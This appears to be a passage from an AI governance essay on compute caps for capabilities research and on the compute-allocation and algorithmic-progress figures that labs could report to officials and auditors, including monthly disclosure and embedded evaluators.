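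A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research might still reveal little about σ, because research could slow by similar amounts at different values of σ. Dean and Larsen suggest a cap of 15% and estimate that introducing it in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their hypothetical example, a lab starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research. If it reduced its experiments in the same proportion as that share, from 64% to 15%, and kept all its labour, research would continue at 44% of its previous speed at σ = 0.71, 48% at σ = 1 and 57% at σ = 2.58. In practice, the cap would also cover the chips that run research agents, so labour would fall too and the three speeds would be even closer together.

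### Figures that labs could publish

These changes can serve as experiments only if outsiders know how the inputs changed. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to give officials and independent auditors standard reports on how they divide their R&D spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. Existing rules either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which figures to report, and companies' voluntary disclosures are patchy.

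Labs should report the compute used for experiments separately from the compute used to run agents. A lab that moves a thousand chips from experiments to agents has traded compute for labour, and a single total for research compute would not show this. Labs should also report final training runs separately, because a delay like Anthropic's could move chips from those runs into experiments.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that enforcing nearly any limit on research inputs requires audited compute reports like those Dean and Larsen propose. Even a rule about when staff may use a new model needs them, because a company could break the rule on chips that nobody monitors. Hidden use would also distort an experiment. If researchers secretly used a new model during the 14-day wait, the benefit measured on day 15 would be too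 small. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access much like an employee's, and they might be able to check for such use.

Labs would have to report results as well as inputs. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking gains in algorithmic efficiency and the fraction of research contributions that come from AI. A lab could protect its secrets by publishing only the combined compute multiplier of the changes it adopted each quarter, measured at a fixed model size and at a larger one. Labs need to report spending at least monthly, because a two-week wait or an eleven-day pause would not show up in an annual total.
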